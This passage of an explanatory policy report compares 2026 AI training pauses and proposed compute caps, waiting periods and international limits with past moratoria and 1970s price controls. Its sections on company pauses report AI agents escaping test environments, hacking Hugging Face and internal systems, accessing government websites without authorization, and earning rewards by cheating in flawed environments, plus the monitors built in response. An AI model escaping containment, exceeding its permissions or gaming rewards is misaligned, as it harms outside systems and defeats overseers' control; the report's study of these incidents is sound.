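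Companies could get around the limits lawfully. In Ireland, some developers planned to generate their own power from the gas network, which avoided the shortage of grid connections but worked against the country's climate targets. The government later adopted a version of this workaround as policy, with a requirement for renewable energy. In the Netherlands, Meta planned a huge data centre in Zeewolde, a farming municipality east of Amsterdam. Amsterdam's moratorium was not the reason for this location, since a site that size needed cheap open land that the city did not have. Public anger over the project led the national government to temporarily ban the very largest sites in 2022, and Meta dropped the plan.

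### Did Singapore's moratorium create the boom in Johor?

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, is the standard example of displacement. It had very few data centres in 2021. By 2024, developers had built, started or planned more than 1,000 megawatts of capacity there, about as much as Singapore had built up over decades.

Singapore's limits clearly contributed to the boom in Johor, which is close enough to serve Singaporean customers with almost no delay. Companies that could not build in Singapore had to build elsewhere. But most of the boom came after the moratorium officially ended in January 2022. Singapore's continued rationing explains some of that later growth, but Johor also had cheaper land and power, and demand for AI rose sharply worldwide after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Singapore is too small to have housed all of that growth under any policy.

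The American export controls probably added to Johor's growth. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips rented them in Southeast Asia, and Megaspeed served such customers from data centres in Malaysia. Some of Johor's growth may therefore have been displaced from China. Nobody seems to have separated these causes, and attributing all of the growth to Singapore's moratorium would greatly exaggerate the moratorium's effect.

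Whether the displacement was a failure depends on the goal. Singapore wanted to protect its electricity supply and meet its climate targets, so a data centre built in Johor instead was a success for Singapore, even though world emissions may have stayed the same or risen. A Malaysian data centre that serves a Chinese company is a serious gap in the American export controls. Any data centre that moves and trains the same model defeats the purpose of a pause meant to slow AI everywhere.

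### American proposals

US moratoria are too recent to show what happens afterwards. In August 2025 St. Charles, a city in Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a large project, and many other towns and counties have adopted similar bans. These local bans are the easiest to avoid, because a developer can often find a site in the next county. New York's statewide moratorium of July 2026 is harder to avoid, but it exempts sites under 50 megawatts, so developers could still build many small data centres and connect them with fast links for some kinds of work.

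Congress has concentrated on electricity costs. The House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the full cost of their power (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). In September Senate Democrats blocked it because they thought it did not go far enough (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, 2026). The vote did not concern a moratorium.

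The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would go much further and stop the construction of AI data centres nationwide until the country had laws to protect people from dangerous AI, protect workers and protect the environment. It sets no end date. Singapore's moratorium also lasted until the government had a new policy, but the same government decided both when the policy was ready and when building could resume. Under the Sanders bill, a divided Congress could keep the halt in force for years by failing to agree on the laws, much as oil price controls lasted until 1981.

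The halt would also leave existing data centres running. Their owners could replace old chips with new ones that do more work for the same electricity, so American compute would keep growing for a while. They could also try to build or rent data centres abroad. The bill's ban on chip exports to countries without comparable laws is meant to prevent that, but BIS would have to enforce it across most of the world, and it has had trouble enforcing export controls aimed mainly at China. However, the customers most likely to use chips abroad would be American companies, whose records and staff American officials can reach.

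## Company pauses in AI training during 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training in 2026. These pauses were voluntary, short and narrow, so they are only a rough guide to what a compulsory pause would do. The pauses between July and September mainly affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards good results.

| Company and time | Trigger | What stopped | Condition for resuming |
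|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July 20 | Agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems | RL for two weeks on the latest models meant for release | New safeguards in place |
| Anthropic, July and August | Models entered real computer systems during tests | Cybersecurity tests, and the riskier RL tasks for several weeks | New monitoring, and a manual review for some tasks |
| OpenAI, September | Agents went beyond their instructions | Training of the most advanced models | The company's confidence in its safeguards |
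| Anthropic, November to January | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, and enough progress on safety |

### OpenAI's pauses

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On July 20, after learning that agents had also compromised its own research systems, the company shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

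Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued. On August 7, OpenAI found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety policy. Astra could then run only in more secure computing environments, and many Astra projects stopped until staff could move them there. The largest RL run OpenAI had planned was still on hold in late August.

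OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company fixed. OpenAI isolated the computers that run code written by models, restricted their internet access and extended automated monitoring to all RL training in which its stronger models use tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they must pause the activity. Even after the pause, monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute that the monitored inference needs, so the same chips do about a sixth less of that work.

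OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). That is encouraging, but an unfamiliar attack would be a harder test, because the company had studied this one closely while improving its monitoring.

Outside checks were limited. METR and another independent group, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the break-in, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. The pause began a week later, so their analysis could not show whether OpenAI was ready to resume.

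In late September OpenAI paused training again, this time on its most advanced models, after its agents had gone beyond their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorization. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), a condition that leaves the decision to OpenAI.

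### Anthropic's summer pause

On July 23, Anthropic began checking its test records, found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. A week later it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another on August 4.

Press reports made the training pause that followed sound broader than it was. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that for several weeks the company stopped training unreleased models in higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises. The statement does not mention a pause in pretraining.

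During the pause, Anthropic built a monitor for these environments, based on one that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Most RL had resumed by August 31, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for a better version of the monitor. The Cost of Living Council similarly released industries from price controls one by one. Anthropic also planned to have METR independently review the incidents.

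Anthropic had already frozen all changes to its RL environments for about a month, starting in April. Staff had been creating environments faster than they could check them, and some contained flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating. During the freeze, the company found problems in over 10 percent of the environments it was using and fixed those environments before putting them back into use.

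An experiment suggests this was a good use of the time. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model without that training behaved much better. But the April freeze did not prevent the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, and the company suspects, but cannot show, that the freeze prevented worse ones.

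### Anthropic's November measures

On November 30, in his second essay, Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the delay in pretraining. During the wait, a new frontier model can't be used for capabilities research, but safety and security teams can use it immediately, according to Parekh. Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Anthropic is delaying the start of its next pretraining run "by at least six weeks, from November to January", according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. He wants time to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

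Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). The company is moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. These moves could slow research more than the delay does, because experiments continue during the delay. How much they slow it depends on how many researchers remain.

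Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. That limits who can use a model but does not stop anyone from training one. The Commerce Department had forced a similar restriction on June 12, when it used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The withdrawal shows that the government can act quickly against a single company, but it is not evidence about a training pause and may even have freed some chips for research.

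### Where the compute went

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the best available data on how a company uses its chips during a pause. After the shutdown on July 20, the compute used for RL training fell sharply. Until August 6, most of the compute that Astra-class models still used went to testing the new safeguards.

The restrictions of August 7 had a very different effect, because they applied only to Astra. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using roughly a quarter of the chips in the RL work OpenAI analysed, and that the total in use fell by only about 2 percent.

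The data cover only some of OpenAI's RL work and do not show how useful the other projects were, and the comparison after August 7 covers a single week. Still, researchers moved most of the chips to other work within days, which supports the assumption that research would continue during a pause limited to the largest runs. Factories under price ceilings shifted production similarly in 1973. Many chips would sit idle only if a pause covered most training, as the July shutdown did.

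### Looking for a rebound

Release dates are a poor way to look for a rebound, and moving chips to other projects does not count as one. The release of GPT-6 Astra was still on hold on August 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but OpenAI had launched it by September 11. The launch is weak evidence of a quick recovery because, when OpenAI announced the two-week pause, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he still expected new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

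Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a model is late because of a training pause, a failed safety test or a federal review. On September 28 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more persistent and the company was worried about unauthorized behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies also go through a voluntary federal review before release, and that the government has not published the details.

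Capability trends don't settle the question either. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, so the acceleration began well before the summer pauses. The estimate is also too imprecise to show the effect of a few weeks without some RL tasks. Anthropic's next pretraining run will start in January at the earliest, and any rebound from that delay won't appear until the run produces a model.

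Rivals do not offer a clean comparison either. OpenAI and Anthropic paused within weeks of each other, so neither shows what the other would have done without a pause. The models that other companies released in the autumn probably came mostly from work begun before the summer.

Customer demand may have slowed any recovery at OpenAI by tying up chips. Astra was so popular that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

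Measuring a rebound would require a company's internal records. The most useful would be the planned and actual start dates of large runs, weekly compute use by purpose for several months before and after a pause, and scores on the same tests for each intermediate version of a model. Similar records from a company that did not pause would help separate a rebound from the general acceleration of AI.

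Those records could also show whether a pause was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose the deception. Some people online in China suspected that "safety pause" could become a convenient excuse for a disappointing training run. A dated training plan from before the pause would resolve most of these doubts, and the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to check one.

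### Too little, or too much to do alone?

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that the six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. His estimate implies that Anthropic will make up about 94 percent of the delay. With the illustrative growth rates used earlier for a six-month pause, that would happen if algorithms kept improving at roughly 85 to 90 percent of their normal speed. This is plausible for a delay that leaves research running, but the estimate is still a model's forecast.

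He expects more from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept it up for every new model, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He welcomes the wait as practice but considers the measures insufficient. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States is not that far ahead of China, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

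Häggström calculates that even six generations of models with a 14-day wait each would add only 84 days, assuming nothing improves during the waits. Researchers could keep working with older models, so the actual delay would probably be shorter. He thinks Anthropic should stop whether or not its competitors do.

Competition is Amodei's main reason for not slowing down much further alone. He considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Altman has discussed a coordinated pause with rival companies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, adds that competition helps prevent concentration of power and that countries have a growing stake in having the best systems.

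Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post used hypothetical percentages to argue against stopping alone. If AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60 percent when someone else does, Anthropic makes a good outcome less likely by stopping. But a company is likely to overrate its own carefulness. The argument also depends on rivals carrying on as before. If one company's pause made others more willing to accept a common limit, stopping alone could be the better choice.

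The summer pauses can't show whether companies follow each other's example, because OpenAI and Anthropic had incidents of their own to deal with. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points to a weakness in Amodei's argument for keeping Anthropic at the frontier so that others will copy its safety practices. Amodei admits that a company can have some of this influence without being in the lead, so Anthropic could fall somewhat behind and still influence its rivals.

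Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had gone public that month, but it gives little support to the idea that a six-week delay is commercially ruinous.

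### How the pauses differ from the 1971 freeze

The 1971 freeze forced millions of sellers to give up price increases they wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, stopped work they considered risky, under rules they wrote and could change. They had little reason to evade those rules, so the pauses provide almost no evidence about evasion under a compulsory limit. A company is more likely to exaggerate a voluntary pause than to break it secretly.

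The 1971 freeze covered most consumer prices, while most of the AI pauses covered only part of one company's training. The July shutdown at OpenAI was closer to the freeze because it was broad and came without warning, so nobody could rush to finish a large run first. But the freeze was set to end after 90 days, whereas the end of the company pauses mostly depended on safeguards being ready.

Both short stops gave people time to write longer-lasting rules. Nixon's officials used the 90-day freeze to design Phase II, and OpenAI used its pause to extend its monitoring. OpenAI had an easier job because it could test its monitors on its own systems and did not have to set rules for an entire economy.

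The AI pauses lasted only weeks, whereas the worst problems with the price controls came after nearly two years. OpenAI paused while some investors were complaining that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's, so it was willing to accept some commercial risk. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses but wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Under such a system, a company would have to keep to a limit even when it thought its models were safe, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to do in these pauses.

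## Projections for proposed limits on AI development

OpenAI and Anthropic could end their pauses when they chose, but a legal limit would have to bind companies that wanted to continue training. No national government is known to have imposed such a limit on frontier training, so the only estimates of how long one would delay AI development are forecasts, mostly by the people who designed the proposed limits. These forecasts depend on assumptions about AI research and could be badly wrong, as economists' inflation forecasts for 1973 were.

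Most of the forecasts concern an "intelligence explosion", which would compress years of AI progress into months or less, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research. If AI systems could do that work, a company could run the equivalent of millions more researchers to build better systems.

### Accounting for compute

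Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project propose the most detailed design, a research cap that relies on audited accounts of how each company uses its compute.

A company would begin by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would list the chip-hours, the type of chip, who started the job, and details such as the model and data. If the job serves a customer, the entry would also show whether the company will use the results in training.

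The company then converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sorts the jobs into capabilities research and other work. AI and people share the sorting. Any work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training, and any AI that staff use to help with these. Chips that are switched off or waiting as spares go into a separate idle category.

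Next, the company publishes the totals. Larsen and Dean suggest a report every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company classed as other work. The company would pick these at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor checks the report, and the company should face real legal liability for false figures as soon as possible, for instance by including the figures in its financial disclosures. A cap can then limit capabilities research to a fixed share of compute.

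Companies could start publishing these accounts before any law required a cap. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every other limit also depends on them, because a company can break almost any rule by doing the forbidden work on chips that no auditor is watching.

### One company under the cap

A company with chips equivalent to a million H100s that used them as in Larsen and Dean's example would spend 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research and 2 percent on serving customers whose data it trains on. Both uses count towards the cap. To meet a 15 percent cap, the company could stop training on that data, cut its research to 15 percent, and divide the freed chips between customers and safety in about the same proportions as Larsen and Dean do.

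| Use (in H100-equivalents) | Before the cap | Under the cap | A year later, with four times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 640,000 | 150,000 | 600,000 |
| Customers | 210,000 | 550,000 | 2,200,000 |
| Safeguards and other research | 80,000 | 230,000 | 920,000 |
| Idle | 70,000 | 70,000 | 280,000 |

Under Greenblatt's equation, the company's algorithms would improve at about 52 percent of their former speed if research labour stayed the same. But AI now does part of that labour and runs on the capped chips. If AI did nearly all of the labour, progress could fall to about 23 percent of its former speed.

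The company regains its lost research compute as it adds chips. If its stock of chips quadruples in a year, as OpenAI's has, it will then have almost as many for research as before the cap. Without the cap it would have had 2.56 million. A cap set at a fixed percentage therefore delays research compute by just over a year but does not slow its growth after that. If the stock grows 2.8 times a year, the delay is about 17 months. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, capability would eventually be delayed by the same amount, and a lasting slowdown would require slower growth in total compute.

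### A delay of about a year

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The simple calculation gives a similar delay, but the AI Futures Project's forecasts also depend on how much AI will speed up research.

The January starting date may be the least realistic assumption. It is only a few weeks away, and most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. The project's median forecast is that AI will outperform top experts at nearly all mental work by July 2027. If that is right, a cap passed by Congress on the act's timetable would take effect too late, and only voluntary action or emergency powers could be quick enough.

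The project's model also assumes that compute grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year whatever happens to AI, but a cap could change that rate. The company in the example more than doubles the compute it sells to customers. If they pay for it, the company can buy more chips, and the cap's effect will wear off sooner. The extra supply might instead push prices down.

*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a variant of the model that separates two skills: finding improvements that still work at large scale, which a company can test fairly easily, and judging whether a better test score means a more useful model, which is much harder to check. If AI gets better at both as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, it outperforms top experts by June 2027. If it learns the harder skill at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. This change in assumption delays the forecast by 20 months,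 more than the cap would.

Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. They published quickly and are not very confident in any detail of the scheme.

The extra year might also come at the wrong time. Lifland and colleagues point out that a constant percentage adds most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. They would rather have it later, when the risk is higher and the models could help with safety research.

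Safety research may not need to take its compute from capabilities research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models taking it from customers instead, which lets knowledge about safety build up sooner without changing when new capabilities arrive. In the main example, doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller to begin with. Rules that also cut capabilities research lower the chance by at most one more percentage point. But the model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it cannot show what a very long pause would achieve. Gan's approach also takes compute from the customers who would gain most under Larsen and Dean's cap.

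### A legal waiting period

Amodei proposes a legally required wait that would work like Anthropic's voluntary one but last 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. It would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. Amodei wants to stop AI systems from building their successors without human involvement, while still allowing the routine uses of AI in research that companies have made for years.

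Lifland expects the wait to delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of wide ranges. He assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he admits is generous. A company would have good reason to argue that an update was too small to count.

Gould and Bostock (2026) got a similar result for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland is little evidence that the model is right.

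| Limit | What it would delay | Projected delay | Forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent cap on capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
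| 14-day wait, as at Anthropic | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |

The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Most of the delays are still longer than a single wait, because each new model is late to start helping build the next.

A longer wait would slow progress more. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies should use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This rule would slow progress most if AI greatly speeds up research. People who doubt that AI will do so have less reason to object, because they would expect the rule to change little.

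Compared with a cap on AI R&D compute, a deployment lag allows faster progress among weaker models and slows it more among stronger ones. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider caps about as good as lags or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would use both, since a cap slows progress immediately and a lag has its effects later. They think the two are close enough that advocates should push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

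### Safety gates and conditional thresholds

Leicht calls the cap on research an input limit and the wait a speed limit. He would use them in sequence with a third measure, safety gates, which block further development until a company meets a safety standard. Input limits are popular because people find them easy to measure and agree on, but Leicht objects that companies could game them fairly easily. He still wants someone to work out the details now, because he expects the speed of AI progress to alarm politicians. He thinks that without a workable plan, they might shut down a company or two or ban new models.

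The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a limit that would take effect only if AI research became dangerous in a specified way. The government would work with companies to decide in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute into products, safety research or defences against misuse. IFP does not think the evidence justifies such a step yet. It also expects that AI could improve much faster than it does today without crossing a threshold, so the plan might not cause any delay.

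Nobody has agreed on the thresholds. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to draft guidelines with companies and outside experts. If the danger never appeared, companies would give up little under thresholds, which is an advantage over a cap. But a threshold works only if officials notice in time that a company has crossed it.

Lifland and colleagues describe a more demanding gate, in which several outside assessors estimate how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe. Their example allows each company a risk of about 1 percent a month. With three companies, the chance of catastrophe would be 42 percent over 18 months and 60 percent over 30. A rule that slowed development would therefore need a lower monthly limit, or the extra months would add to the risk. They consider this approach the best in principle, but it needs more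 preparation than a cap and depends heavily on the assessors' judgement.

### An international ban on large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the strictest proposal, an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would monitor runs above 10²² FLOP and could examine the training data, under certain restrictions. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms.

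A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, and a hundredth of that in the 10²⁶ FLOP run described at the start. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them, so no government could stop people from using those models. The agreement would instead limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, to prevent large improvements.

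Other proposals set the limit anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP for a different purpose, to identify models that may pose systemic risks. The proposals differ partly because it is hard to say how much compute makes a model dangerous, and that amount changes as algorithms improve.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting an expert panel revise the compute limit quickly. If a new model matched an older one's test results with less compute, the panel could lower the limit. The limit would include a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. It would be easier to administer than Phase II's cost rule, since one number would apply to everyone.

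### Disputes over classification

Auditors enforcing a research cap would rely on companies' descriptions of their research, much as price officials relied on companies' cost figures. The word "capabilities" also has no sharp definition, and Larsen and Dean accept that many cases are difficult. They count work that advances both safety and capabilities as capabilities research, which makes it harder for companies to pass that work off as safety research. But the rule also gives companies a reason to drop safety projects that happen to improve their models.

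Larsen and Dean do not think their basic audit could catch a company determined to evade it. Executives might lie, or staff might hide work from them. Even without deception, people under pressure to meet a target may choose whichever label helps them meet it. Larsen and Dean believe stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent for capabilities research, or two-fifths more than the law allowed.

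Lifland and colleagues would remove the reason for the dispute by requiring companies to spend perhaps 70 percent of their compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research, and to publish the results and most of the code from that research. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals. The price controllers of the 1970s had no similar rule. Under the proposal, though, companies might keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to their strongest models. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a safety share of around 5 percent and see what companies published.

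A waiting period would lead to disputes over whether a model is new enough to count and whether a given use of it is research. With conditional thresholds, the dispute would be over whether a company has crossed one. A FLOP limit needs the fewest judgements of this kind, since auditors mainly have to count operations. But the proposed agreement also restricts research on algorithms, so inspectors would still have to decide what a piece of research was for.

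### Exempt companies

A limit that covered only frontier companies would exempt all others, much as Phase II exempted small firms. A frontier company might then pay an exempt one to do work that the limit prohibited it from doing itself. Lifland and colleagues would bar companies covered by their rules from buying data generated by outside AI systems or training on data from their own customers.

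IFP does not want any limit to systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. A voluntary cap does badly by that standard, because a company that joins gives up research while its rivals continue. Audited accounts would help if companies were willing to slow down together and lacked only a way to check on one another, but would help much less if one company preferred to race.

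The international agreement would leave fewer gaps. At the practical speed used earlier for the 10²⁶ FLOP example, about 950 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, so the ban would apply to many companies well behind the frontier. The monitoring threshold is much lower, at roughly the amount of computation 16 H100s could do in a week. It is meant to be high enough that hobbyists training small models would not cross it by accident. With such broad coverage, inspectors would have to monitor far more runs than under a limit on a handful of companies.

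### Inspectors

Phase II officials had to monitor millions of businesses, while a limit on frontier AI development would cover only a few companies. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that compute is measurable and that few companies have enough of it for frontier work. Large clusters of chips are also easier to find than small price increases in shops.

Part of the problem in the 1970s was that managers understood their companies better than the Price Commission did. Most designers of the proposed AI limits want auditors to work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. They could read the records of computing jobs, compare them with what the chips were doing and interview researchers. Lifland and colleagues think these auditors, whistleblower protection and government enforcement should together be enough within the United States. They also suggest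 that AI could help with the audits.

This is a better answer than price officials had, but it depends on having enough skilled auditors. IFP recommends that Congress give CAISI at least 184 staff and $84 million a year. Managing a response to automated AI research would probably take substantially more, and the 184 staff would also have other duties. IFP believes the threat of legal action may already be enough to enforce domestic limits without new technology, but it is less confident about agreements between countries.

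Each design requires different inspections. To enforce a wait, auditors must know which model each internal job uses, and for a research cap they must also know what the job is for. A ban on large runs requires them to know less about a company's research, but they need a reliable list of chip clusters, including those outside the company. Al Ramiah and colleagues would go further and build limits into the chips themselves, which could reduce the need for inspectors, though they accept that not all the hardware methods are ready to use.

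### Ending a limit

Oil price controls lasted until 1981 partly because removing them would have hurt people who had come to depend on them. Most of the proposed AI limits carry the same risk. Each legal waiting period would end after a set number of days, but the rule would remain in force, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Larsen and Dean intend their cap as a temporary step toward a stronger system, so the end of the cap might bring tighter limits instead of a return to unrestricted research. IFP hopes that safety research would let companies resume the work that crossed a threshold, but nobody has yet specified how much progress would be enough.

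Lifland wants to prevent the development of extremely dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. This condition for ending an international slowdown is sensible if the danger is as great as he thinks, but it is very hard to test. Officials could reasonably disagree for years about whether anyone had met it, while customers and investors waited.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favours caps that rise gradually at an adjustable rate, because nobody can know exactly when extra time will be most useful. A pause that came too early would hold AI at a stage where safety work achieved less, and might not add any time at the dangerous stage. However, companies would press for every adjustment to favour them.

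What a limit covers also affects what happens when it ends. Lifland warns that delaying only training runs produces a "software overhang", a stock of better methods that companies have found but not yet used in a large run. Those methods could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when training resumed, and competitors could steal them in the meantime. A cap on research compute would reduce the overhang by slowing the discovery of new methods, but companies would still accumulate chips that they could switch back to research when the cap ended.

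### American limits and limits that include China

Competition from China also limits how long the United States could delay AI development. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at about four to eight months. They estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and methods. They conclude that the United States could delay for at most about a year on its own, which is about as long as the delay they hope for from a 15 percent cap.

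Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American companies used 15 percent of their compute for capabilities research and Chinese companies used 64 percent, the Americans would still have about twice as much total research compute. This comparison is generous to the United States, because rival American companies would not share their compute, while China might pool its own. Parrack considers this objection and the possibility that export controls fail or that the United States loses its lead by accident. Smuggling and foreign rentals make the failure of export controls a serious concern.

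Lifland and colleagues think an agreement with China could provide years or even decades of extra time, but would be much harder to arrange and to end safely. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that whether governments accept an agreement can depend on whether each can tell that the others are complying. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, but thinks restraint between countries would be more difficult.

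Embedded auditors would also be harder to get accepted abroad. A US agency can send staff into an American company under American law, but China and the United States would first have to agree on whose inspectors could see what. They would also have to look for undeclared chips. IFP wants to begin with test sites and a fully verifiable data centre, so that governments could test the equipment before they needed it.

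A long agreement could also leave a great deal of compute unused for capabilities research, which both countries could use to race if the agreement collapsed. Lifland and colleagues have proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter this, but governments would have to accept a threat to some of their most valuable infrastructure. If governments needed an agreement before inspection methods were ready, each country might have to temporarily shut down the large majority of its AI chips, including those serving customers.

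## Polls and the politics of keeping a freeze

Congress let the wage and price controls expire in April 1974, despite popular support, because unions, businesses and senior officials had turned against them. Over the following years, about half of Americans told Gallup that they wanted the controls back. An AI pause would face some of the same pressures, but the burden would fall on different people.

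### Why Nixon imposed controls he expected to fail

The economists Abrams and Butkiewicz used Nixon's secret recordings of his conversations to study why he changed his mind about controls. In *The political economy of wage and price controls*, they conclude that he wanted to improve his chances in the 1972 election. In February 1971 he said that broad controls in peacetime "will not work". A few days later he acknowledged that they had strong public support and could be used for "cosmetic reasons", but thought it was too early, according to UDaily's *Nixon tapes research unearths surprises*. Abrams and Butkiewicz infer that he expected a freeze to hold prices down only briefly, and so wanted it close to the election.

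In July 1971 Nixon said he had never seen an American politician lose over inflation, but had seen many lose over unemployment. Controls would let him stimulate the economy to create jobs while hiding the effect on prices until after the election. Late that month he still called controls a scheme to socialise America. He announced them on August 15, less than 15 months before the election, after Treasury Secretary Connally told him that the average person would take a freeze to mean he was serious.

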